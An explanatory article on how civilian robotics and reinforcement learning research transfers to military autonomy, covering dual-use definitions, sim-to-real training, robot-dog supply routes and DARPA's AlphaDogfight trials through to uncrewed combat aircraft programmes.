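# How civilian robotics and reinforcement learning research reaches military autonomy

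## What is transferred, and by which routes

Military autonomy covers machines in military service that move, navigate, fight or decide with little human control, whether or not they carry weapons. Fighter aircraft, four-legged robots and small drones now have some autonomy. Many of their methods and parts came from university laboratories, student theses, drone races and consumer robots. Armed forces paid for a good deal of that work, so "civilian research" describes where people did the work better than it describes who financed it.

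A transfer happens when a military user adopts an algorithm, motor design or finished robot that civilian researchers or companies made, or when an engineer leaves a civilian job for a military one. Tracing these transfers requires terms from both arms control and machine learning.

### Two meanings of dual-use

The US Office of Technology Assessment coined "dual-use" in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes, according to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026). The paper is by a roboticist at New York University and an arms-control researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Dual-use" has since acquired two meanings. In arms control and export control, it usually means technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates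 about technology and society, it covers anything with a good or harmless main purpose and a second, potentially harmful use that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin use this broader sense because they worry about terrorists and criminals as well as armies.

One of their examples, an open-source surgical robot that somebody could misuse to cause harm, shows how the two senses differ. If a criminal altered its software to injure a patient, that would be a dual-use problem in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, since no armed force is involved. If an army installed the same robot in a field hospital, the narrow sense would apply but the broad one would not, because operating on wounded soldiers is hardly a harmful use.

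The broad sense also excludes a case that most people would call central, in which an army laboratory pays for robotics research because it wants better robots for soldiers. The broad sense requires that developers did not intend the military use, but here everyone expects it. The narrow sense works better for tracing transfers. It also avoids disputes over which military uses are harmful. Righetti and Boulanin themselves accept that military use is not necessarily misuse.

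Either way, the label doesn't show how much work separates the two uses. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), which is about large AI models rather than robots, calls this the convertibility cost. It includes the extra research, military hardware fitting, testing and time needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one. Where the convertibility cost is low, outsiders have trouble telling one use from the other. Righetti and Boulanin similarly note that a theoretical robotics paper takes more effort to misuse than a mature software package. They rate flight-control software for drones as riskier than the surgical robot because misuse needs less adaptation and can do harm on a larger scale.

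### How a machine learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. *Booster Gym* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a complete example for the Booster T1, a two-legged robot.

The state is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, including joint angles and speeds, the mass of each part, the friction of the floor, and any shove the robot is receiving. The observation is only the part of the state that sensors measure. The T1's observation has 47 numbers, including the speed its operator has commanded, the direction of gravity, and the position and velocity of twelve joints. An action is a set of twelve target positions for those joints, which the program sends fifty times a second. A simpler controller in each motor then calculates the torque.

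The reward is a score for each step. Wang and colleagues add up 22 terms. Matching the commanded forward speed earns up to 1 point and a collision costs 1. Most of the remaining terms are small penalties, for wasted power, jerky movement or sliding feet. The policy is the trained function that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's internal numbers so as to maximise

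$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over random outcomes. The goal is to maximize the expected discounted reward.

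An invented example shows how rewards, chance and the discount factor interact. A robot has three steps left, and its training uses a discount factor of 0.9. A lunging policy earns 2 points on the first step, but the robot then falls over and earns nothing more. A steady policy earns 1 point per step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so it is the better policy. If the steady robot has a one-in-four chance of slipping after its first step and earning nothing more, its expected total drops to 0.75 × 2.71 + 0.25 × 1, or about 2.28, which is still better than the lunge. But with a discount factor of 0.5, the steady policy is worth only 1.75 even if the robot never slips, so training would produce a robot that lunges.

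Real projects set the factor much closer to 1. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 0.99. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues at Amazon found in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that 0.97 was helpful for plain walking and 0.99 for copying whole-body human movements such as dances. At fifty decisions a second, a reward one second away keeps about 60 percent of its weight under a factor of 0.99 but only about 22 percent under 0.97.

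Training begins with a policy network whose actions are close to random. The training program runs the policy, records the rewards that follow each action, and adjusts the network to make actions that did better than expected more likely. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward to expect. Wang and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this kind of robot training, which limits how much a single update can change the policy. They also give the critic information that the real robot's sensors don't provide, such as the exact force of a push. The robot doesn't need this information because it runs only the policy.

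Hardly any of this is specific to walking. The same algorithm can train a program for air combat if researchers replace the reward for matching a speed with one for getting behind an opposing aircraft. When a task has an opponent, researchers often use self-play, training the policy against copies or earlier versions of itself so that the opposition gets harder as the policy improves. Self-play suits simulated dogfighting, such as the US military's AlphaDogfight contest of 2020.

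### From the simulator to the machine

Trial and error on a real robot is slow and breaks things. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey by He and Xu (2026), reports that the RT-1 project took 17 months and 13 robots to collect about 130,000 human demonstrations. Simulated robots can fall without damage, and thousands can train at once. *Multi-Gait Learning* ran 4,096 in parallel. He and Xu put the turning point around 2021, when the simulator Isaac Gym moved both the physics and the learning onto one graphics chip and ran a hundred to a thousand times faster than its predecessors. In 2022 Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. In 2025 Seo and colleagues trained a humanoid, which is harder to balance, in 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

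Computing power is therefore no serious obstacle to an army or militia that wants a walking policy. Such a group still needs a robot, and the 15 minutes don't include the weeks or months spent choosing settings. But Seo and colleagues published their code and settings, which spares the next team some of that work.

Roboticists use the word "transfer" for a step of their own. Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation so that it works on a physical machine. The obstacle is the reality gap, the set of differences between the simulated world and the real one. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate it from the performance gap, which measures what those differences do to a particular policy:

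$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

Aljalbout and colleagues list mostly mundane causes for the gap between simulation and reality. Simulators treat limbs as perfectly rigid, though real ones bend, and simplify how feet stick and slip. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, so real motors deliver less torque than simulated ones. On real robots, commands also arrive late and parts wear out. RL makes the problem worse because it optimizes for reward, and a gait can get high reward by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, then fail on a real robot.

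The usual remedy is domain randomisation. The designer trains the policy across thousands of simulators that differ at random, rather than in one that uses a best guess for each physical quantity. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a project on low-cost humanoid walking, varies joint properties by plus or minus 50 percent, so a joint with a nominal friction of 1 might have 0.6 in one copy of the robot and 1.4 in the next. Seo and colleagues vary mass, friction and the delay before an action takes effect. They also shove the simulated robot every five to ten seconds, or every one to three in their hardest setting. A policy that depends on one exact friction value scores badly on average across the copies, so training favours policies that cope with the whole range. If the real robot falls within that range, it is in effect one more copy, which is why Aljalbout and colleagues can say that a perfect simulator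 is unnecessary.

The method has limits. He and Xu recount that in 2018 Tan and colleagues could not get a four-legged robot to walk by randomising the physics alone. They first had to improve their model of the actuator, the motor unit that moves a joint, usually with its gearing, sensor and drive electronics. A year later Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the hand-written actuator model in their simulator with a learned one, and their policies worked on the real ANYmal robot without further training, even for getting up after a fall. Wang and colleagues warn that randomising too much can also produce overly cautious policies.

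Hardware and training methods depend on each other. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that actuators with little delay and consistent torque are easier to simulate, and so easier to train for. Publishing a good actuator design therefore makes published training methods more useful, which has mattered a great deal in the history of legged robots.

A paper on its own is weak evidence that another team, military or civilian, could easily reproduce its result. He and Xu graded one transfer claim from each of 185 papers and found no independent replication that met their definition. This does not make the results wrong, since the field has many working robots and several groups release code with their papers.

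### Choosing targets and getting around

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is close to the wording in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, if they need no further human input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Academics instead describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories, respectively.

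No definition of autonomous weapons has general international agreement, and the American one depends on the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. A crude turret that fired at anything warm would qualify without any machine learning. Small changes in wording also affect what counts. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress would cover weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own, and the "or", read literally, would include weapons that only identify targets. The American definition may also change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive that contains it within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the instinct behind the order correct but says the order will achieve little unless the definition changes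 too.

Most of the research that reaches armed forces from civilian laboratories falls outside all of these definitions because it concerns movement. In September 2023, US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Go1, a commercial robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot's own software moved its legs while a person controlled the trigger remotely, which made it an example of military autonomy but not an autonomous weapon system. To make it one, engineers would have to add software that finds targets and decides to fire, which they could do without changing the walking software.

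The distinction between mobility and targeting matters for policy. United Nations talks in Geneva have historically concentrated on weapons that select and engage targets, as SIPRI notes, so other military uses of AI receive little or no attention there. *Mapping the Innovation*, a 2016 SIPRI working paper, reports that several delegations feared a new protocol could hold back civilian innovation because much of the underlying technology could be dual-use. A ban confined to targeting would not restrict research on gaits and flight control, but it would also leave out most of the transfers in air combat, legged robots and small drones. Better mobility has military value because it determines where a weapon can go and how close its operator has to stand.

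### Five transfer routes

A civilian advance can reach a military user in at least five ways. Several of the clearest examples involve robot dogs and come from a Reuters investigation, *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026).

- Publications and code: ROS, open software whose makers intended it for civilian robots, now supports military ones through a version called ROS-M, as Righetti and Boulanin report.
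- People: Gavin Kenneally, once a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, founded Ghost Robotics, which supplies US special forces.
- Products: the US Army has agreed to buy four Unitree robot dogs since 2023, according to the procurement records in The Wire China's *While Politicians Fret, Unitree Is Selling Robots Across America*.
- Companies: in 2024 the South Korean arms maker LIG Defense & Aerospace bought 60 percent of Ghost Robotics for $240 million.
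- Funding: between 2010 and 2020 the US Army financed an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories whose research included legged movement.

These routes overlap. Kenneally's case involves a person and a company, and the Army had also funded his research at Pennsylvania. LIG bought a firm that already sold mostly to military and government customers, so the purchase moved an existing military supplier into a larger arms group and transferred nothing new from the civilian sector. Funding differs from the other routes because the military user is involved before the result exists. An army that pays for research may influence which problems people work on, and it can follow the work as it progresses. If it also lets the researchers publish, everyone else gets the results too.

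The routes also leave different amounts of public evidence. Purchases appear in procurement records and takeovers in the business press. A download of open code leaves almost no public sign, and what an engineer learned in one job and applies in the next leaves none. Purchases and takeovers will therefore look more important than they are, because reporters can find them. The evidence also has a national slant. According to a Utrecht University note on Verbruggen's 2019 article *The Role of Civilian Innovation in the Development of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, most research has looked at the United States, and the dynamics are quite different in China because the line between public and private is blurred there.

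### Traffic in both directions

Technology also moves from military to civilian use. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, describes dual-use as the movement of capabilities among humanitarian, civilian, policing, border and military settings. Data, procurement habits and ideas of responsible action move with the machines. One of its examples is an armed drone that governments first test in exceptional circumstances and later adopt for policing at home.

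Robot dogs show how a technology can pass from military-funded research into commercial products and back into military use. The US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA paid American universities for work on legged movement, which the universities published. According to researchers who took part, Unitree drew on that work to build cheap commercial robots. One of these later appeared on Chinese state television, armed and on exercise with Chinese troops. The American military has also bought Unitree robots. The Army Research Laboratory had funded part of the original work, and The Wire China found that the Army, in a waiver request for one purchase, described a Unitree robot as "highly applicable and effective" for the laboratory's research.

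In this case, military research led to a civilian product, which later entered military service. The direction of flow depends on which stage is examined, so a claim about it needs a starting date.

### What would show a transfer

A shared method does not prove a transfer. If an air force trains a drone with PPO, which Wang and colleagues used to make a humanoid walk, both groups could have learned the algorithm from the 2017 paper that introduced it. Public availability does not prove a transfer either. Anybody can download *Booster Gym* and a policy that its makers have already trained, which makes military use possible but does not show that it has occurred.

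Anyone claiming transfer has to specify what was reused and which military user reused it. "Reinforcement learning" is too vague a description of what was reused, and "the Chinese military" is often too vague a description of the user when the known buyer is one unit or contractor. Recognisable code, a purchase order or an acknowledgement by the user is strong evidence of transfer. A citation shows that somebody knew of the work. Physical resemblance is harder to weigh, because engineers who face the same physics often arrive at similar shapes. The evidence linking Unitree to the American laboratories is partly citation and partly resemblance, and the company says it developed its motors and controllers independently.

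The hardest part is the counterfactual contribution, which is how much sooner, better or cheaper the military capability arrived because of a particular piece of civilian work. If an army fields a walking robot in 2026 with the help of open research, and its contractor would otherwise have needed until 2028, the research contributed two years. If another laboratory would have published the same idea six months later, the research contributed six months, however much of the design the army copied. Substitutes matter for the same reason. Martina notes that Boston Dynamics, an American company, built its robot dog Spot with different technology. The existence of military robot dogs therefore cannot be attributed to any single actuator design, although one design may still have done a good deal to make them cheap.

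Direct evidence on this point is scarce. In a rare example, the Army compared the Unitree robot with the alternatives in its waiver request and said that the robot's movement capabilities were very different from theirs. That comparison needs some discounting, because a buyer who wants a waiver has every reason to make the alternatives look poor. Where no such comparison exists, the best substitute is usually a record of how much time and money a rival team needed to do the same without the civilian work.

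## Air combat: from simulated dogfights to flying aircraft

In August 2020 a computer program beat an experienced US Air Force pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). Heron Systems, an American company with about 30 employees, had trained the program by reinforcement learning for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA organised and paid for. Other companies' software has since flown real F-16s for DARPA, and the Air Force is now buying uncrewed fighters. There is good public evidence about the methods used in the contest, but less about the methods used in software closer to military service.

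### From Atari to air combat

Research on automated air combat is much older than modern RL. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), which describes Lockheed Martin's entry to the contest, dates the field to the 1950s. Early programs followed rules written by experts or treated a fight as an optimisation problem. The paper also cites a program that beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school in a military simulator in 2016, four years before AlphaDogfight. That program used "genetic fuzzy trees", an evolved set of graded if-then rules, and no deep RL.

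The newer approach grew out of research on games. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a long-standing military contractor, built and ran the contest for DARPA. APL's account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), cites Atari games, Go and StarCraft II as cases where RL had outperformed human experts. All three results came from DeepMind, a civilian laboratory owned by Google.

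An Atari joystick has a short list of possible actions, so DeepMind's early algorithm, the deep Q-network, could estimate the value of each one and pick the highest. That method does not directly suit an F-16, whose stick, rudder and throttle can take any position within a range. Researchers can reduce flying to a menu of manoeuvres such as "climb" or "turn", but this limits what the agent (the trained program) can do. They can instead use a continuous-control algorithm, whose network outputs the control positions directly. PPO, the usual algorithm for walking robots, can do this, as can soft actor-critic, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2018 and Lockheed used two years later. According to Pope and colleagues, most earlier deep-RL work on air combat either used a menu of manoeuvres or relied on crude simulators.

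The contest simulator also had civilian origins. *Autonomous control of simulated fixed wing aircraft*, a University of Bath technical report from September 2018, introduced an open-source package called Gym-JSBSim. It connected JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly, to the OpenAI Gym interface, a standard way for a learning program to send an action and get back an observation and a reward. In the Bath experiments, agents trained with PPO learned to hold a heading and an altitude but did less well when they had to turn. Pope and colleagues say the contest simulator was based on this package, which APL extended to handle several F-16s and to display the fights better.

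APL already had some relevant software from an internal project begun in 2018, which combined open-source libraries into a system for self-play later called the Coliseum. The Coliseum picks stronger opponents more often than weaker ones and estimates their strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Once the newest version of an agent wins often enough, a copy of it joins the pool of opponents.

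### Eight teams and a simulated gun

DARPA chose the contestants through a consortium that develops autonomous technology for the armed forces. They were Aurora Flight Sciences (a Boeing subsidiary), EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. The smallest had four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

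In the first two rounds, in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought programs that APL had written. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. "BUD FSM" recognised the state of a fight and followed a script, for example braking hard so that a pursuer would overshoot. The most advanced had learned by self-play. The pandemic delayed the final, so DARPA added an online round in May 2020 in which the teams fought each other. The final took place online on August 18–20. The teams fought APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second. On the third, the top four competed in a knockout, followed by the match against the pilot.

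In November, the agents struggled simply to fly the aircraft. In *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the final, programme manager Colonel Daniel Javorsek recalls that by January the agents' flying looked to pilots a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres.

Each fight put one simulated F-16 against another for up to 300 seconds, with guns only. The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone that extended from its nose, reaching about one degree to either side of the centreline. The rate of damage depended on the distance $d$ in feet:

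$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000$$

Aiming from outside that range did no damage. A second of accurate aim did 1 unit of damage at 500 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that represented the ground. If time ran out, the fight was a draw.

The agents received the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation, rotation and remaining health. Pope and colleagues state that the simulator added no sensor noise. An agent therefore never had to search for its opponent or work out which way it was turning.

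In the semi-finals Heron beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 to 2. Heron then won the final 16 to 4. In the last match Heron's agent, Falco, fought an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights.

### Inside Lockheed's agent

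Heron did not publish its agent in comparable detail, so the best-documented entry is the one that came second. Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, has two levels. Three low-level policies each know how to fight in their own way, and a policy selector above them decides which one flies the aircraft. Each of these four networks learned by soft actor-critic, which changes the usual goal of RL by adding a bonus for randomness:

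$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[ r_t + \alpha \, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ is the weight given to that entropy. Pope and colleagues leave out the discount factor for simplicity, though their training uses 0.99. If two turns look equally good, the entropy bonus favours a policy that keeps trying both, which helps it find tactics it would have missed by settling on one too early.

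The simulator rewards the agent only for damage. An untrained agent may never happen to point its nose at the opponent, and then it has nothing to learn from. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for steps towards a good shot, with advice from fighter pilots. Most of these rewards depend on two angles. The track angle measures how far the agent's nose points away from the opponent, and the adverse angle measures how far the agent is from a position directly behind the opponent's tail. Dividing each by 180 degrees gives numbers between 0 and 1, written $\bar\theta$ and $\bar\phi$.

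The first low-level policy, Control Zone, tries to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its main positional reward is

$$r = (\bar\theta - 2)\, S(\bar\phi) - \bar\theta + 1$$

where $S$ is a smooth switch that is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. The other two policies, Aggressive Shooter and Conservative Shooter, replace this with a simpler penalty, $-\bar\theta^{4/9}$, which depends only on where the agent's own nose points. Working out both formulas for four simple positions shows why the policies fly so differently.

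| Position | Control Zone reward | Shooter reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent behind the opponent, pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose | −1 | 0 |
| Tail to tail | 0 | −1 |
| Opponent behind the agent, pointing at it | −1 | −1 |

Control Zone gets the same low score for a head-on pass as for having an enemy on its tail. The shooters get their best possible score for either a head-on pass or a perfect position behind the opponent, so they learn to attack from any side. The exponent of 4/9 also makes them aim precisely, because it raises the penalty for pointing 18 degrees off target from 0.1 points to about 0.36.

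All three policies gain reward for putting the opponent in their cone and lose it for being in the opponent's. Aggressive Shooter's weight on a hit rises from 2 at a distance of 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, while Conservative Shooter's stays at 3. A further penalty, meant to keep the aircraft off the hard deck, reaches half its maximum at 1,300 feet, while there is still room to pull up.

Lockheed trained the low-level policies separately and froze them. The selector then learned which one to use, with a reward close to the contest's scoring. During a fight, the active low-level policy moves the controls 50 times a second, and the selector chooses a policy 10 times a second. In one fight plotted in the paper, the agent started with an advantage and closed in, overshot its opponent after about ten seconds, recovered, and got a steady run of shots between about 22 and 26 seconds.

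The team trained the agent on a rented Amazon computer with eight graphics chips, and some low-level policies trained for up to a month. The agent first fought easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half its fights, the training program added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' agents, about thirty in all. The same network running on two types of graphics chip gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million, and over thousands of control steps this difference turned some wins into losses. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

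Pope and colleagues compared thirteen versions in 300 test fights each. The first won 157 and lost 105, and the version they entered won 191 and lost 57. The remaining fights were draws. They report that the entered version beat a graduate of the F-16 instructor course 5–0 at the final event, a result that received far less attention than Heron's.

The team thinks a training shortcut contributed to its loss to Heron. To give the shooter policies more practice at close range, it had made practice fights longer by multiplying the health of both aircraft by ten. The team suspects this trained the agent to favour a good position for the next exchange over immediate damage. In the final, the agent landed 7 percent more shots than Heron's but from further away, and it tended to break off inside 800 feet while Heron's kept closing in. The agent's inputs also left out the opponent's health, so it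 had no way of detecting when one more shot would finish the fight.

### Why Heron won

Heron's vice president of research, Brett Darcey, credited the win to using RL for everything, from moving the controls to choosing tactics. *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports his view that some rivals relied on expert systems, which follow rules written by people, and others on hybrid or hierarchical designs. A system with hand-written tactics can use only the tactics its designers thought of. Dividing the work between levels, as Lockheed did, builds in assumptions about which skills matter. An end-to-end agent can find tactics that no designer had in mind, and Heron's found the fast head-on gun attack, which the contest's scoring rewarded.

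Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, gave a more specific reason. Falco changed its controls about 10 times a second, while most rivals seemed to change theirs about 50 times a second. Bell said in Aviation Today (2020) that the slower rate made Falco fly more smoothly, because it had to line up a path that would hold for the next few seconds. When Heron's and Lockheed's agents met nose to nose, both did damage, but only Lockheed's aim slipped out of the cone for fractions of a second. Bell told Aviation Week that this difference decided many of their fights.

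Falco also had a great deal of practice. It trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. DeepMind had used a league for StarCraft II, though that likeness alone doesn't show that Heron copied it. Reports of the total amount of training conflict. *AI Versus Ace*, a newsletter article, gives 4 billion dogfights, or roughly 12 years of experience. Those numbers can't both be right, since they would make each dogfight a tenth of a second long. Aviation Week mentions "at least 4 billion training examples", and if an example is one control decision, 4 billion of them at 10 a second come to about 12.7 years. The figure almost certainly counts decisions. (Aviation Week's own equivalent is 30 years, without a calculation.)

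The contest is good evidence that RL could beat hand-written tactics in this simulator, because both finalists used it. It is weaker evidence that end-to-end RL beats hierarchical RL, because Heron and Lockheed also differed in control rate, training opponents and rewards, and nobody compared the two approaches with those held equal. Lockheed attributed its defeat to the health setting and the missing input, which it could have changed while keeping its two-level design.

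### What a score of 5–0 shows

DeMay and colleagues conclude that the trials showed AI agents could surpass human experts, but they concede "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Falco's main strength was its aim, which depends on knowing exactly where the target is. Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who commented on the event for DARPA, called the targeting superhuman but warned that such information is never available in real fights.

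The simulated gun also made the task easier, because its cone did damage instantly and needed no trigger. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target and decide when to fire. Bell said the simplified gun spared Heron from teaching the agent when to shoot, and that training data for this would have been scarce.

Another difference was the pilot's habits. Air Force training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles too close to head-on, because a mistake could kill both. The simulator didn't enforce these rules, and Javorsek said both aircraft broke them routinely. But Banger had spent years following them. He said afterwards that he might not be comfortable flying into a position where he could hit something, and that the AI would exploit this. A machine without this caution would have the same advantage in a real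 war, where the training rules don't apply, but it would also risk a collision, which had no consequences in the simulator.

Some of the conditions favoured the human pilot. Banger was spared the physical strain of hard turns, which would have tired him in a real aircraft, and unlike Falco, he could learn during the event. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer in each successive fight, though he never hit Falco. In the fifth, he took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic because Heron's earlier agents had crashed in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had trained that weakness out before the final.

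Five fights are also a small sample. An agent with only a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. The way Falco won and Lockheed's own 5–0 result both make such a narrow advantage unlikely. But the agents faced one human opponent at a time under one set of rules, so the fights can't show how a group of pilots would do after a month of practice against them. The score shows that RL had produced very accurate close-range gunnery in a simulator with perfect information. Javorsek similarly said that the AI had beaten the pilot "in this limited environment".

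### Into a real cockpit

AlphaDogfight was the first stage of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that began in 2019. ACE used dogfighting to study whether pilots would trust a machine to fly while they managed the wider battle. For example, DARPA paid the University of Iowa to fly Air Force test pilots in two-seat L-29 jets with sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses, which could indicate whether they trusted the AI.

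DARPA originally planned to try the agents on small drones before full-size aircraft. It skipped that step because it had access to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL each flew the X-62A over several days in December 2022 with a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The opponents and weapons were simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who then managed ACE, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator.

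Dogfights against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. In the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots could switch the AI off at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

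Moving the policy from simulator to aircraft took a lot of repair work. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* adds that engineers sometimes produced a new version within a day. The flights show that a well-funded team with a suitable test aircraft could close the gap between simulation and real flight in less than a year.

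Officials said that the agents "performed well in general" but refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security, so nobody outside the programme can say how well they fought or compare the flights with the 2020 simulated score. Hefron argued that asking who won missed much of what the team was testing, which is fair for a programme about safety and trust. In its video of the tests, DARPA says the X-62A never broke the human norms for safe flight. Falco constantly broke the training rules in simulation, so the flying agents probably fought under tighter limits than the simulated ones.

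Certification was another obstacle. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in the same briefing that no process existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The flights still continued in 2024, since a test aircraft with a safety pilot doesn't need such approval. Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that the X-62A flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet that May.

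More recent tests have begun to deal with the information problem. In April 2026 the X-62A carried a Legion Pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI from Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division used the pod's data to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. Intercepting an aircraft is easier than outfighting one, but the agent had to work from real measurements, which neither Falco nor PHANG-MAN did.

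### Successors in late 2026

ACE's successor at DARPA is Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which covers combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. At that distance pilots depend on radar and missiles, and they often don't know exactly where the enemy is or what it is doing, a problem that better aim does little to solve. AIR will use F-16s that carry a kit called VENOM, which lets the pilot switch between human and AI control without any change to the jet's core software. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of these aircraft at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a pilot on board. Tests with several aircraft at once are still to come. By September AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

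Europe has a similar project. In 2025, the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced that Helsing's Centaur agent had flown a Gripen E fighter in practice engagements beyond visual range. These were also test flights with a safety pilot.

The American programme closest to service is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a family of uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. By the end of July both were in production, and the first FQ-44 built in Ohio had left the line (Ryan, 2026, *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*). Trevithick reported in September that the Air Force wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). In October General Atomics brought in a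 Boeing subsidiary to help it build FQ-42s faster (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*).

The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft, which lets it replace one company's software without replacing the jet. Officials call this "software sold separately" (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the service selected six companies for this work, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* describes a continuing competition with three other firms. One supplier is Shield AI, which the Air Force had chosen by February (Singsit, 2026, *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*).

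In 2021 Shield AI, now a CCA supplier, bought Heron Systems, the company that won AlphaDogfight. The purchase links the contest to the new aircraft, but it doesn't establish that Falco's code, or anything trained in the same way, will fly in a CCA. Much of a CCA's work will be following routes, keeping formation and sharing sensor data, and a program that excels at head-on gunnery is not obviously useful for those tasks.

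In July a CCA also fired an AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, according to *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, 2026). The launch shows that the aircraft can carry and fire the missile. Whether a CCA is an autonomous weapon system depends on who selects the target, which the launch alone doesn't show.

### Which of these systems use reinforcement learning

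Companies and armed forces use "AI" for almost any software that flies an aircraft, including hand-written rules as well as trained networks. The table gives the terms each source uses.

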